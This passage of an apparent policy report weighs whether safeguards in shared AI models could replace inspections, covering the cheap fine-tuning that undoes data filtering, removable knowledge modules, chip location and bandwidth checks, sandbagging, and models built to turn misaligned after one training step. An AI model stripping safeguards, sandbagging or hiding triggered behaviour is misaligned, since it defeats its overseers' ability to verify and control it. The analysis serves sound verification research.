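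Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein language models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering out this data lowered performance on viral proteins but hardly changed performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, increasing model size improved the filtered models on viral proteins by only 36 per cent as much as it improved the unfiltered models, compared with 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

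The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data, which restored performance almost completely at every model size. The most expensive case, a full recovery on the basic prediction task at 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a type of graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI. At $4 an hour, that would cost $47 to $79. The recovered model was very slightly worse on other proteins, which would probably not matter to an attacker.

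Servers for AI work commonly hold eight such GPUs. If the 12 to 20 GPU-hours of work on the protein model divides evenly among them, it takes one and a half to two and a half hours. The Manhattan Project scientists allowed one to three years for undoing denatured fuel if no separation plant was ready. One year is about 3,500 times as long as two and a half hours.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the 1946 figure included processing enough material for a significant number of bombs, while the figure for the protein model covers only restoring what it could do before. A violator would still need time to make something dangerous with it. But a government that already owns a server is like a country with a separation plant ready to run, which the scientists estimated would need only some months. Suitable servers are far more common than separation plants, and universities and ordinary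 companies own or can rent them.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would also cost under $100. They used the GPU time that O'Brien and colleagues reported for their attacks to calculate that one run needed about 10 GPU-hours, and priced each hour at $5. The estimate is for repeating the longest attack in the original study. Maiwald and colleagues treat that attack as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still showing resistance under it. Even if a full recovery took ten times as long, it would cost less than $1,000.

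Both estimates assume that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. The data for viral proteins is mostly public, but for other subjects it may be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. They think that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Dangerous material might be harder to collect than their harmless proxy.

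Neither study tested a model as large as the ones governments would argue about. A protein model with 3 billion weights is hundreds of times smaller than a leading general model. Maiwald and colleagues used a single design for their models and trained each one only once. They also tested only one kind of attack, and think there may be others that need fewer resources.

### Confining a capability to removable parts

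If a supplier wants to give different countries different capabilities, filtering requires a separate training run, at full cost, for each version. For example, a hospital system in one country might need virology knowledge that the supplier would rather keep from another country.

Roland and colleagues tried to get several versions of a model from one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. The main part of the model learns from ordinary text. The virology module, for example, always learns from virology papers, while the main part learns from them only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge should collect in the module. After training, the developer can delete any module before handing over the weights.

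One experiment used a model with 800 million weights and a separate, removable module for each of four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Deleting a module removed about as much of its subject as filtering the training data, and the rest of the model worked nearly as well as before. The method also replaced five training runs with one. The same pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

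GRAM is also less affected than filtering by mistakes in sorting the data, which are inevitable with trillions of tokens. Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels on only half the training data. Filtering then worked badly because the main model was trained on the unlabelled papers. With GRAM, much of what the model learned from those papers still ended up in the right module, apparently because the module had already specialised in the subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method, which confined knowledge of biology in a model trained on Wikipedia.

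This arrangement is attractive for a supply bargain because the supplier could keep the complete model on its own servers, give most recipients a version without the sensitive modules, and give a trusted laboratory one of those modules. The supplier would have to delete the modules from the shared copy rather than just switch them off, because switching a module back on restores the capability at once.

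Deleting a capability with GRAM does not make it harder to relearn than filtering does. Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, which they describe as representing a limited adversary, and they expect an attacker with substantially more to recover part of the capability. GRAM makes filtering cheaper and more flexible, but it does not lengthen the time it would take a party to an agreement to undo the safeguard.

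### The defenders' reply

People who work on these methods know that the safeguards tested so far have been easy to undo, but many would answer that the experiments used small models. If safeguards become harder to undo as models grow, today's results may be a poor guide to the models that matter.

In the protein study, recovery took more computing in larger models. It took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (a measure of total computing) at 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues say the computing required could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

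Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to make it rise faster. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and then used some of the removed documents against the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one:

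| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed by about 20, with little damage to the model's other abilities. But two million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text used to train that model.

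The figures also show that larger models take more computing to attack, but that this increase is smaller than the increase in training computing. Between the smallest and the largest model, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly. Each token takes about nine times as much computing in the larger model, so the attack took roughly seven times as much computing overall. Training the larger model took about 80 times as much, because it was nine times as big and was trained on nine times as much text. With suppression, the computing needed for the attack rose about fiftyfold, which is much better but still less than the increase for training. For any party rich enough to join an agreement on leading models, the attack would therefore take a smaller and smaller fraction of the computing used for training as models grow.

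Rathi and Radford report that their best filter caused a 7,000-fold slowdown in a model with 1.8 billion weights, meaning that the filtered model was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. This figure measures how much medical ability the model lacked after filtering, but doesn't directly measure how long the model would take to learn medicine. In their fine-tuning tests, larger filtered models needed less text to catch up, as a share of their original training, than smaller ones did. The protein study found the opposite, so the trend may depend on the kind of model.

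If the rise in cost between the protein models of 150 million and 3 billion weights continued at the same rate, undoing the safeguards in a model with a trillion weights would cost between $40,000 and $400,000. With 1,000 GPUs, the work would take between half a day and five days. This estimate is rough, because no experiment supports extending the trend that far and a leading general model is very different from a protein model. But it would have to be too low by a factor of about 100 before the work took a government with 1,000 GPUs a year.

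Safeguards can also work in layers, and *Deep Ignorance* has the best evidence for this. Filtering left the models able to use dangerous information supplied to them, while circuit breaking made them worse at using it. Models with both resisted several kinds of attack better than models with either one, but no combination survived when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with information. Layers take longer to undo only if the attacker has to remove them one after another, and a single round of fine-tuning may weaken several at once.

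Safeguards outside the model may be more promising. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data on a particular group of viruses to predict its proteins well, and that data on other viruses could not easily substitute. Controlling access to the most sensitive data would therefore make it harder to restore the capabilities that filtering removed from a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing open-weight risks an area of mutual interest, since the models cross borders and no single developer controls them. Rival governments might well cooperate on keeping such data away from terrorists.

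Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the job difficult enough. A well-filtered model may already meet that standard for an amateur, but a government has its own biologists and laboratories and could commission a $200,000 dataset without anyone outside noticing.

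## Safeguards placed in chips instead of models

Training or retraining a model requires chips, which resemble nuclear material much more than weights do. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and removing one leaves an empty slot. Few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Some researchers therefore want to build safeguards into the chips.

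The resemblance holds only for large quantities. A single server can undo the filtering in a small model, and no agreement could keep track of every server. Chip safeguards are therefore of limited use for protecting a shared model from tampering. They are much better suited to a mutual limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Somebody first has to locate the chips, either through declarations and site visits or by monitoring the factories that make them. After that, a safeguard in each chip could confirm that the chip has not moved, or that it is not being used for anything forbidden.

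### Locating a chip by signal delay

To check a chip's location remotely, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time t. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d must satisfy

d ≤ c · t / 2

where c, the speed of light, is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within two milliseconds puts the chip no more than 300 kilometres away, and probably within 200, because light is slower in optical fibre. The operator can make the chip look farther away by holding back the reply, but cannot make it look nearer. Several landmarks together narrow down the area.

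Location verification needs little new equipment. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia's chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks, so they would need only a firmware update, and fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is what American export officials mostly want to know. It is less useful for an agreement that limits training, because a chip moved from a declared data centre to a secret one across town would still pass. The check also can't show who is using the chip or what for.

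The secret key is the main weakness, because if an engineer extracts it, another device can answer from the permitted location while the chip works somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A chip that is switched off or packed in a crate does not answer at all, so someone has to check in person when a chip stops answering.

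Location checks reveal only a chip's general location, and they could replace most routine inspector visits to count chips at declared sites. They shorten the interval between checks from months to perhaps a day but do not lengthen the time needed to undo the safeguard, so they are closer to the seismic stations of the test-ban talks than to denatured fuel.

Like the stations, the chips need occasional inspection. CSET found signal-delay checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a think-tank study, warns that an operator could stage the tour or fake it with AI-generated video.

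### Location checks in use and in American law

Companies have started to use location checks, though for export control rather than for any international agreement. Nvidia introduced a free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. It estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

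Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not list the chips it covers. Voltgrid News reports that the tool relies on signed self-reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest GPU generations, and that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location. Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites to check that the products are still there, so for now the tool supplements inspection rather than replacing it.

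It also provides no information about chips that have already disappeared. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

The main US bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. Periodic audits at the customer's site and signal-delay checks would both count, and the department would choose between them, so the bill treats inspection and technology as alternative ways to meet the same requirement.

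Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the audits are only "periodic". An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move things beforehand, so visits need to be random or made at very short notice. The criticism is fair and would apply equally to an international agreement.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes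 Foster's account easier to believe.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

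### Limiting the traffic between chips

A chip's location does not reveal whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. One way to separate the two activities is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips.

Chips training a large model communicate constantly, because they work on different portions of the data and then have to combine the adjustments they calculate for the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of adjustments at two bytes each comes to 2 terabytes. Chips serving a finished model need to send out only its answers, at a few bytes per token.

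Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips connected quickly to each other but very slowly to everything else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the outside connection carries one megabyte per second. It could carry about 250,000 tokens a second, enough to serve several thousand people at once. But sending one set of training adjustments would take about 23 days, and a large training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

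The group could still train a model by itself, but not a very large one. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If the 128 chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would need about 60 years to perform that many.

The advantage for an agreement is that inspectors would not have to read anyone's code, which is probably the access that companies and defence ministries would resist most. They would need to inspect the cables and keep monitoring them, because an engineer could add another overnight. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more automatic version, in which the hardware checks how a cluster is connected and limits how many chips can join it.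 That would reduce the work of checking cables but require new or modified hardware.

Better training methods could weaken the protection. If researchers found a way to train with one five-hundredth of the communication, the 23 days in the example would shrink to a little over an hour. That is still slow, but a determined government with many such groups might accept the delay.

A bandwidth limit also does little against smaller jobs. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes far fewer than 128 chips. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its graded attempts, uses much of its computing to generate those attempts, which needs much less communication than ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover these later stages of training and the everyday use of models as well as the first large run.

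### A guard processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It adds a small secure processor to each AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that detects tampering and, in one version, responds by destroying the chip. The secure processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with.

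Suppose an operator declares that a group of chips is running a weather model. The secure processors compare what is in the chips' memory with the declared job and report to the verifier whether they match. The verifier learns nothing else, so the operator's code and data stay private. If this system worked, it would replace an inspector who reads the code and logs, and it could operate continuously. It could also enforce a limit instead of just reporting a breach.

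A data centre could show that it had not carried out a forbidden training run without accounting for every hour of computing. It could keep a register of its chips' work and show that too little time was left unexplained for such a run. With 10,000 chips, a 30-day month has 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can account for 95 per cent, 360,000 are left, too few for a violation that needs a million. But three such data centres would together have 1.08 million unexplained chip-hours, which would be enough if they could train a model jointly. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained hours across the whole country, including those at data centres that look too small to matter.

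Inspectors would still need to check FlexHEG devices at chip factories and in data centres. Older chips lack these devices, so the parties would have to retrofit those chips, lock them up or monitor them in some other way.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such devices could be fitted to existing chips within one to three years, but they did not predict that anyone would do it. Two years later, the tools in commercial use do much less. Fleet Intelligence can report a chip's location and whether its software is intact, but a foreign government could not learn from this what the chip is computing. Nvidia's chips can also run approved code in a protected mode called confidential computing, though Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

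### One side's safeguard, the other's back door

A government that buys foreign chips may see a built-in control as a hidden back door that lets the supplier spy on the chips or switch them off. China has already reacted this way to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. In July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged back-door risks, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and soon published a statement opposing kill switches. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20.

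No public evidence showed that the H20 contained a back door. The Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, but it raised suspicion about the H20, which was already on sale.

Some American critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features would create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit, including in allied countries that rely on American technology. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the bill, replies that modern GPUs already have most of the necessary functions and that location software could not detect what a chip computes. It contrasts the bill with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with secret algorithms and a built-in way for the government to read private messages. Under the bill, companies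 would run the checks and notify the government only after confirming that a chip had been diverted.

This is a reasonable answer to an American customer, but it would hardly reassure Beijing, because an American company subject to American law would run the checks. The answer also doesn't apply to FlexHEGs, which can read a chip's memory and cut its connections. If somebody hostile controls a FlexHEG's rules, they can use it to stop permitted training runs as well as forbidden ones.

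The two sides could design and inspect the device together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes making the whole system open source so that any government could check the design for hidden functions. Under a mutual limit, both countries' chips would carry the same device, whereas an export rule puts it only in the chips that one country sells to others.

An open design shows what the device is supposed to do, but not that the devices installed in a data centre match the design. The parties would have to pick finished devices at random and take them apart. If one in a thousand had been altered, they would need to examine about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is practical when there are millions of chips, provided that the experts can recognise an alteration. The AI chip beside the secure processor is harder to check, since its design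 is a commercial secret and it could have a back door of its own.

### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker concludes that governments could accept rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, where the parties would verify compliance through mechanisms built into those chips. Baker compares the main obstacles with ones that governments overcame in nuclear arms control.

States might have to reveal where their data centres are. But nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation.

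Baker also finds that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and undetected violations would not be in the record.

The optimism depends on engineers developing ways of checking the hardware that are secure, affordable and protective of private data, even when inspectors have access to it, and on governments setting up an initial inspection system that they could expand later. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect most of the verification methods they studied to need years of research and development. By late 2026, location checks were in commercial use, but they were the easiest part of the engineering. The United States and China had not agreed on even a limited inspection system.

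Baker's comparison also assumes that ordinary chips can't be used to get around the rules, and that governments will care enough about AI to accept burdens like those of nuclear agreements. Baker thought in 2023 that governments probably cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

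## Confirming that a shared model has the safeguard claimed for it

To check that uranium fuel is as dilute as its owner declares, an inspector sends a small sample to a laboratory, where a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, measures the proportion of uranium-235. Any competent laboratory will get nearly the same figure, and the owner gives up little more than a few grams of fuel.

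Anyone with a model's weights can read each one exactly, but nobody can calculate from them whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A verifier has to examine how the developer made the model, or test the model itself. The argument for substituting safeguards for inspections works only if this verification requires less access than the inspections it would replace. Whether it requires less depends on what the supplier claims.

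### Three claims and the access they need

| The supplier's claim | What would support it | Who gives access |
|---|---|---|
| We left the dangerous data out | The training data and records, and a rerun of parts of the training | The supplier |
| The model lacks the capability | Tests, including attempts to restore the capability | Whoever holds the weights |
| We hid nothing harmful in the model | Training records and tests after further training, though neither is conclusive | Mostly the supplier |

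Different governments care about different claims. The recipient's neighbours and the supplier's rivals want to know whether the model gives the recipient help with weapons. The recipient is more likely to worry that the model contains something that serves the supplier.

### Checking what went into the training

Suppose a supplier says it filtered certain virology papers out of the training data. The verifier has to establish that the declared data contain no such papers and that the supplier trained the shared model on those data alone.

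The verifier could check the data by running its own filter on the supplier's premises and taking away only a count. To check that the weights came from that data, Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning parts of the training. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training. The verifier would pick an interval, start from the copy saved at its beginning, train on the declared data, and compare the result with the copy saved at its end. Comparing hashes lets it do this without taking any weights away. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes completely if a single weight changes. The hashes therefore match only if the rerun reproduces the original exactly. This takes deliberate engineering, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently.

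Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier would have to sample. If the training has 1,000 intervals and the supplier used undeclared data in 100 of them, a verifier that reruns 50 at random has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the supplier used undeclared data in only one interval, the chance is 5 per cent. One interval might be enough to undo the safeguard, because in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, medical text equal to about 0.01 per cent of the training data restored what filtering and suppression had removed. Each interval in this example is ten times that size. The verifier would therefore catch a supplier that ignored the filter, but probably not one that added a little text in one interval.

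The records are also among the developer's most valuable secrets, since they show what data it uses, in what proportions, and how it trains. The safeguard would spare the recipient some inspection only by subjecting the supplier to more. This could still be worthwhile, because a supplier that gives one model to twenty countries would need one thorough examination, whereas checking how those countries use the model would require visits to all of them. But the arrangement puts the greatest burden on the supplier, which usually has the most bargaining power.

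Even if records show that the training data was filtered, the model may still know some of what the filter was meant to remove, because filters miss documents and a capable model can work out some things from the documents that remain.

### Why tests cannot prove absence

One correct, detailed answer to a dangerous question shows that a model has the capability. A failure to answer has several possible explanations. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse. The testers may have asked badly, had too little time or access, or lacked a technique that nobody has published yet. Scher and Thiergart add that a developer, or the model itself, may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

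Asking more questions adds only limited assurance. Suppose testers ask 3,000 questions and get no dangerous answer. If the questions are a random sample of what users ask, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the model gives a dangerous answer to no more than about one in 1,000 questions. At that rate, somebody who asks a million questions could still get 1,000 dangerous answers. A violator would also look for wording that works rather than ask at random. No set of questions represents a model in the way that a gram from a well-mixed batch of uranium represents the whole batch.

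Tests of the model as delivered also miss what it could do after further work. Hossain and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate safety only on the original model, which can make its protection look better than it is. When they built TamperBench, the field had no standard way to measure tamper resistance, and defences were hard to compare because teams used such different attacks and scoring methods. Tests for an agreement would need to include serious attempts to restore the capability by fine-tuning the model, giving it documents and connecting it to search tools. If these attempts fail, the testers can report that a team with a certain budget and dataset could not restore the capability. That result is useful, but it depends on the team's ability as well as the model, and a government may have a better team.

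Full access does not remove the uncertainty either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". It also acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger, and that the models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Anthropic built the models and has all the weights and records, so a foreign verifier with a few weeks and partial access could hardly be more certain. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

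### Properties hidden in the weights

A recipient might fear that the supplier has set a trap, such as a model that behaves well until the recipient adapts it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that question-and-answer testing, however extensive, cannot show how a model will behave after even one more step of training.

The proof relies on the fact that different weights can give identical answers. Take a toy model that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 2 and 3, it turns an input of 1 into 6. With weights of 0.02 and 300, it also gives 6, and the two versions agree on every other input too. But training adjusts each weight by an amount proportional to the other. Suppose one step lowers each weight by 0.0001 times the other:

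- 2 and 3 become 1.9997 and 2.9998, and the answer is still almost 6.
- 0.02 and 300 become −0.01 and very slightly less than 300, and the answer is about −3.

No question could have told the two versions apart before the training step. A real network has far more spare weights, and Bakman and colleagues showed that somebody can arrange them so that one training step on harmless data makes the model give a chosen forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of spare weights, so larger models can hide more of them.

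Bakman and colleagues also built language models with this flaw. They trained the models to give good answers in their current state and bad answers after one simulated step of further training. The models passed standard tests of privacy, refusal and honesty, then failed them after a single step of fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless data. The researchers do not claim that the flaw is common in ordinary models. In an agreement between states that distrust each other, though, the main concern is that one of them could build in such a flaw deliberately.

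The theorem applies to testers who can only query the model. A recipient that has the weights can also fine-tune a copy and test the result. This would expose the trap if the fine-tuning triggered it, so a hospital that adapts a shared model should test it again after each round of fine-tuning. The recipient still cannot try every kind of training in advance. Reading the supplier's training data would not be conclusive either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data can pass safety screening and still produce a misaligned model.

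### Testing a model without handing it over

A recipient that has the weights can run any tests it likes. Other governments, and a recipient that wants to check the model before signing, have to test a model that the supplier still keeps secret. The testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a supplier that knew them could train the model to fail only those.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, could protect both sides. It is a closed-off part of a computer's hardware that runs only approved code and whose memory the computer's owner cannot read. A test might go as follows:

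1. The two sides agree on the code that will run the test.
2. The supplier loads the weights and the testers load their questions, both encrypted.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.
4. It also computes a hash of the weights and code, and signs the hash with a key stored in the chip.
5. On delivery, the recipient computes the hash of the weights it has received. If the hashes match, this is the model that the testers tested.

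The last step, matching the model to the one that was tested, is easier for a shared model than for one that stays on the supplier's servers, because the recipient has the whole file. But the match fails if the supplier changes anything after the test, and Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify their models between outside testing and release. They suggest secure audit trails, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a small number of changes. Audit trails help less with dangerous capabilities, because a small amount of fine-tuning can restore one.

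Scher and Thiergart consider this approach mostly solved in principle, apart from their doubts about the security of existing chips. In November 2024, Nvidia's form of enclave, called confidential computing, worked on only one H100 GPU at a time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13. Nvidia had not designed the feature to resist advanced physical attacks, and a government that owns the machine could take as long as it needed to carry them out. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a production-ready version would take one to four years.

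Cryptography can show which model gave an answer without relying on the security of a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by a team from the company and several universities, describes FlashProve, a prototype for this purpose. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can then attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

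The main difficulty with such proofs has always been the amount of computing they need. FlashProve still uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). That is too much for everyday use but not for occasional tests. On one H100, it handles about 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion weights. A test of 10,000 questions at 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours and cost little more than $100 at $4 an hour. Checking all the proofs would take an ordinary server about two days.

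FlashProve acknowledges some gaps. It proves its protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so people have to compare them by hand. The provider also runs the proving software, so it would presumably see the testers' questions. The proof shows only which model answered, so a model that is sandbagging would still produce valid proofs.

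For the most thorough tests, Scher and Thiergart favour a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the weights or the test questions. Testers there could fine-tune the model and examine its internal workings, which is hard to arrange in an enclave because both sides must approve the code beforehand. No such facility exists, and they call building one that rival states would both trust "a tall order". Confirming that the supplier has brought the right model may also be hard. Scher and Thiergart also propose a jointly built AI system that would run the tests and report only the results. The parties would then have to confirm that this second model was competent, honest and hard to manipulate, and they would face the same problems as with the first.

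Scher and Thiergart regard secure testing as a set of fairly narrow engineering problems and effective testing as a long-term scientific task. If they are right, states may be able to prove that they tested the correct model long before they can agree on what the results mean.

### What METR learned from the unpublished evidence

Outside reviewers have tried to check a leading developer's claims about its models, though under much friendlier conditions than an agreement between rivals would offer. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. Its review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based on the company's internal version of the report, which contained material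 that the public version left out.

They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that had read only the published report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

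METR's access was still limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but not independently check its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it made no redactions.

METR had much more access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and how much its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but readers had to take those conclusions largely on trust.

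The difference between the public and private versions mattered here too. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to that threshold.

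An American company was unwilling to publish this evidence partly because its competitors would read it. The company would presumably be even less willing to show the evidence to Chinese inspectors. A supplier state could let an evaluator it trusts see everything and report only the conclusions, but the other parties would then be relying on an organisation that the supplier had chosen and could restrict.

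In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore recommends that evaluators concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that outside scientists can judge both the risk and the evaluators.

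For a shared model, the parties could at least write down a testable claim, for example that a joint team with 5,000 GPU-hours and an agreed dataset could not raise the model's score on an agreed set of questions above a stated level. A claim like "The model is safe to export" can't be tested in this way. Publishing all the evidence for the testable claim would be risky, because a detailed account of an attack that nearly succeeded would also help the next attacker.

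## What inspectors would still have to find

A government that wants a capability its shared model lacks can get it elsewhere without tampering with the safeguard. The argument for cutting inspections depends on the other parties noticing if this happens. Denatured fuel similarly delayed a weapons program only if there was no hidden separation plant. Inspectors would have more to look for with AI, because a government can train, download, steal or copy a dangerous model.

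### Four ways around a safe model

Training a capable model is expensive for a company, but many governments could afford the full cost. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need about 4 million chip-hours, or five and a half months on 1,000 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $16 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a good deal to that.

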